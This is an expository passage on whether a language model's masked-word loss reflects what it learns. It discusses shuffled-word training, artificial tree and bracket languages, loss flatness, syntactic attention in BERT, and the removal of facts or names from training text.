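In their reply, *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) showed that these models had learned something about normal word order. They trained a linear classifier to tell from two words' vectors which word came first in an ordinary sentence. With 2,000 training examples, it was right 82 percent of the time for the ordinary model and 66 percent for the fully shuffled one. It performed at chance for a model that received no information about positions.

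They traced the surviving information to three sources. First, Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before the software split them into tokens. If it splits *Togo* into *To* and *go*, the two tokens stay together and in order wherever the word is moved.

Second, shuffling a short sentence often leaves neighbouring words together. If every word must move, "chickens cackle loudly" can only become "cackle loudly chickens" or "loudly chickens cackle", and each keeps one original pair of neighbours.

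The third source is sentence length. Some words, such as *thank*, are typical of short sentences, so the words in a sentence are a clue to where it ends. To test this, the researchers trained small models on randomly drawn words. The models learned something about positions when short and long sentences had different word frequencies, but not when the frequencies were the same.

Ravishankar and colleagues also tried harder tasks. On six of them, the fully shuffled model scored on average 8.1 points below the ordinary one. In WinoGrande, a model must work out whom a pronoun refers to, as in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". The ordinary model scored 62.9 percent and the shuffled one 55.7, compared with 50 for guessing. The designers of WinoGrande had filtered out questions that a model could answer from word associations, which probably explains why word order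 mattered more here.

The reply weakens the claim that word order matters little in training, because the models trained on shuffled text always had some information about it. Good results on later tasks still don't show that a model knows grammar, since the same models did poorly on agreement. *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) adds a test on word analogies, where shuffling within sentences changed scores only slightly and sometimes improved them. It notes that researchers have not yet widely confirmed the proposed explanations.

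### Equal loss, different contents

Shuffling changes both the score and what the model learns. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) instead kept the score fixed in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. This is hard with natural text, so they generated artificial text for which they could calculate the correct probability of every hidden word.

Even a perfect model has some loss on such text, because the hidden word is partly unpredictable. If the correct probabilities at a blank are 0.7 for *ducks* and 0.3 for *geese*, a model that gives exactly these has an average loss of

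$$-(0.7\log 0.7 + 0.3\log 0.3) \approx 0.61$$

and any other prediction does worse. Models that reach this minimum everywhere must therefore give the same probabilities for every blank that can occur in the text.

In one of the artificial languages, random grammar rules generated each sentence as a tree. The researchers trained models with 235 million parameters to fill in blanks, froze them, and trained a linear classifier on their internal vectors to identify particular nodes of the tree. This measures how much of the sentence's structure is easy to read from those vectors.

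They trained one model in the usual way and another with an added objective designed to make its vectors less useful for later tasks without raising the masked-word loss. They also considered an imaginary model, the lookup table, whose internal representation of a sentence consists only of the correct probabilities, so its loss is perfect by construction. Tasks A and B concern different nodes of the tree, and accuracy is in percent.

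| Model | Masked-word loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual training | 3.204 | 89.9 | 49.2 |
| Training designed to harm later tasks | 3.206 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2 | 39.7 |

The lookup table has the best loss but the worst accuracy. The tree is evidently easier to read from the ordinary model's vectors than from the correct probabilities. The first two models have the same architecture, and they differ by 0.002 in loss and about seven points in accuracy.

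The second model was worse by design, so it shows only that such a difference is possible. Two other comparisons used ordinary training. When Liu and colleagues kept training after the loss had stopped falling, accuracy on later tasks still rose, by 1.6 points in one language and 4.0 in another. Larger models also did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss, by 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 points in the three languages tested.

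### Flat and sharp solutions

Liu and colleagues explain these differences by the flatness of the loss around each solution. In a flat solution, small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss, while in a sharp one they raise it quickly. The measure is the trace of the Hessian, $\mathrm{Tr}(H)$, which adds up how steeply the loss curves upward along each weight. If every weight $\theta$ receives a small independent random change $\varepsilon$ with variance $\sigma^2$, the loss at a minimum rises on average by about

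$$\mathbb{E}[L(\theta+\varepsilon)] - L(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$$

On a third task from the tree language, the ordinary model had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7 percent, while the deliberately harmed model had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2 percent. The same random disturbance would therefore raise the harmed model's loss about 2.4 times as much. The trace also fell as accuracy rose during continued training, and it was lower in larger models.

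Liu and colleagues argue that training finds flat solutions because text is unpredictable. Even a perfect model gives *geese* some probability when the word was *ducks*, so every batch of text still pushes the weights a little. These pushes are larger in directions where the loss is sharper, and Liu and colleagues prove that they gradually move the weights towards flatter solutions with the same loss. The proof covers a simple training method with very small steps, starting from a model that already has the lowest possible loss. Their experiments used a different method, AdamW, so the theory is consistent with the results but doesn't fully explain them.

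A language of brackets makes the link between flatness and content clearer. Every sentence has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, in any order. The network must predict one hidden bracket. In "( ) ( _", two opening brackets and one closing bracket are visible, so the hidden one must be closing. A small network can fill every blank correctly with two neurons that count the difference between opening and closing brackets. It can also do so with many random neurons whose outputs combine to give the right answer for each training sentence, which amounts to memorising the sentences.

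The later task is to count the difference in arbitrary strings, including unbalanced ones. Liu and colleagues prove that if the flattest solution's output layer is retrained on $n$ examples, the network makes no errors on this task with probability at least $1 - 2^{-n}$, which is more than 99.9 percent for ten examples. The memorising network's neurons have no particular connection to the count.

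The two bracket networks learned different things but agree on every sentence in the language, so no masked-word test within it could tell them apart. This is a stronger result than the earlier example of two birthplace models with the same eight correct answers, because those models would have disagreed about people with misleading names. Only testing the bracket networks on strings from outside the language, or looking inside them, would reveal the difference.

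Models of natural text, however, are far above their lowest possible loss, so differences in their scores can still reflect differences in what they have learned. Also, except in the bracket example, the experiments measured what information a linear classifier could extract from the vectors, and the model may not have used that information to fill in its blanks.

### Grammar appearing during training

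The best evidence for a link between the score and what the model learns comes from tracking one mechanism during training. In a trained BERT, some attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. For a blank where *nests* belongs, one head might attend to the adjective *ugly* and another to the verb *builds*. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, call this syntactic attention structure. They measured it as training progressed by building dependency trees from the attention weights and comparing them with linguists' trees.

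In three training runs of the smaller BERT, the masked-word loss dropped sharply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Syntactic attention appeared abruptly at the start of this drop and then levelled off. Soon afterwards, while the loss was still falling, accuracy rose on BLiMP, a test that pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones. The model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher pseudo-log-likelihood, the score that BEAR uses for encoder models.

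The order of events suggests that syntactic attention helps the model learn grammar, but both might depend on something else. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the training objective to

$$L(x) = L_{\mathrm{MLM}}(x) + \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

where $L_{\mathrm{MLM}}$ is the usual masked-word loss, $D(x_i)$ contains the words that depend grammatically on $x_i$, and $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive $\lambda$ penalises syntactic attention and a negative one rewards it. Suppose a text has 400 linked pairs with an average $\gamma$ of 0.5. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the penalty is 0.2, enough to matter beside a masked-word loss of about 2.

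The table shows the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three runs. GLUE is a collection of language tasks for which the researchers fine-tuned each model.

| Syntactic attention | Masked-word loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

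Penalising the structure throughout training made both the loss and the grammar score worse, and the sudden improvement in grammar never occurred. This supports a causal link. It is better evidence than removing heads from a finished network, because the model had all of training to learn a substitute.

The model trained with a reward for the attention structure had the same grammar score as the ordinary model but a much higher loss. It typically gave the hidden word a probability of about 9 percent, compared with about 17 percent for the ordinary model. The model trained with a penalty for that structure had a lower loss than the rewarded model but also a lower grammar score, so ranking the two by masked-word loss would favour the penalised one.

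Chen and colleagues think syntactic attention competes with another useful strategy. When they penalised syntactic attention, the loss began to fall sharply much earlier, at around 6,000 steps, which suggests the model was learning to use the context in some other way. A brief penalty at the start may let the model learn this other strategy first and still develop syntactic attention later. The brief penalty lowered the loss slightly, but the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. When the penalty lasted too long, the sudden appearance of syntactic attention never occurred.

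The reward may have done harm partly for a reason other than competition. A permanent reward pushes the model to attend to grammatically linked words even when other words would be more useful for filling the blank. The result may therefore reflect the effects of exaggerating the structure more than those of the structure that arises naturally.

The claim that syntactic attention is necessary for grammar is also too strong. With the structure penalised throughout training, the model still got 67 percent on BLiMP, where guessing would give 50 percent, and the researchers acknowledge that such models find other ways to represent some of the grammar. The penalty also discouraged every head from attending to the most informative words, whether or not any head specialised in a relation, and this may have caused some of the damage.

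The score and the mechanism changed together in ordinary training, but not under the interventions. Among ordinary models trained from different random starting weights, those with more syntactic attention were not better at grammar.

### Removing facts from the training text

Similar experiments with facts have used autoregressive models, so they are only indirect evidence about masked-word models. For example, Oji and colleagues removed every Persian sentence about certain subjects before continuing an English model's training on Persian text.

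They also tried deleting only the sentences that mentioned both the subject and the answer. These made up just 0.6 percent of the Persian text, but deleting them lowered accuracy in Persian from 46.6 to 40.0 percent. The full deletion had lowered it to 32.4 percent. The researchers suspect that the model had also learned facts whose subject and answer appeared in different sentences.

One test of which facts had carried over from English compared questions the model could answer in English with questions it couldn't. With all sentences about the subjects deleted, the model answered 39.9 percent of the first group correctly in Persian and 24.4 percent of the second. Before any Persian training, the English model scored 27.5 and 24.1 percent, so the first group was not simply easier. Some facts did transfer, mostly about subjects that appear often in English text.

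The choice of wrong answers could reverse this finding. The table shows the share of facts known in English that the model also got right in Persian after the deletion.

| Wrong options | Facts of general interest | Facts about Persian subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Close alternatives | 41.5% | 25.0% |
| Drawn at random | 48.7% | 55.2% |

With random options, Persian facts seem to transfer better, although their subjects are rare in the English text. A Persian name is enough to pick an Iranian city over cities elsewhere. With close alternatives, this cue helps much less and the order changes. The 25 percent figure is rough because the model knew only 24 of the 114 Persian facts in English. In this study, accuracy followed the contents of the training text fairly well, but only when the test left little room for guessing.

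In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) used software to replace names in the training text with placeholders, such as PERSON184, that stayed the same throughout a document. The software missed 10 to 13 percent of the names. The researchers trained pairs of models that differed only in this step, then fine-tuned both for each test.

For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, accuracy on LAMA's factual questions fell from 34.7 to 3.9 percent without the names. When the input included a passage containing the answer, accuracy rose from 43.2 to 48.5 percent. The researchers conclude that the model had learned to rely on the passage instead of memory.

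The first result is less informative than it looks, because Cohen and colleagues also replaced the names in the test questions. A question about where PERSON1 was born has no answer without a passage, whatever the model has stored. The placeholders may also make the second test easier, because their labels show which names are people and which are places. Cohen and colleagues report that the pattern held when they varied the use of placeholders at test time, and that other ways of corrupting the training text helped much less.

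The models trained without names had a higher training loss but did better on questions with a passage. The higher loss may not mean that they were worse at predicting words, because each model's loss was measured on its own version of the text, and a placeholder's number may be harder to predict than a familiar name. To compare how well the two kinds of model predict words, the researchers would need to test both on the same blanks, such as ordinary words in sentences without names.
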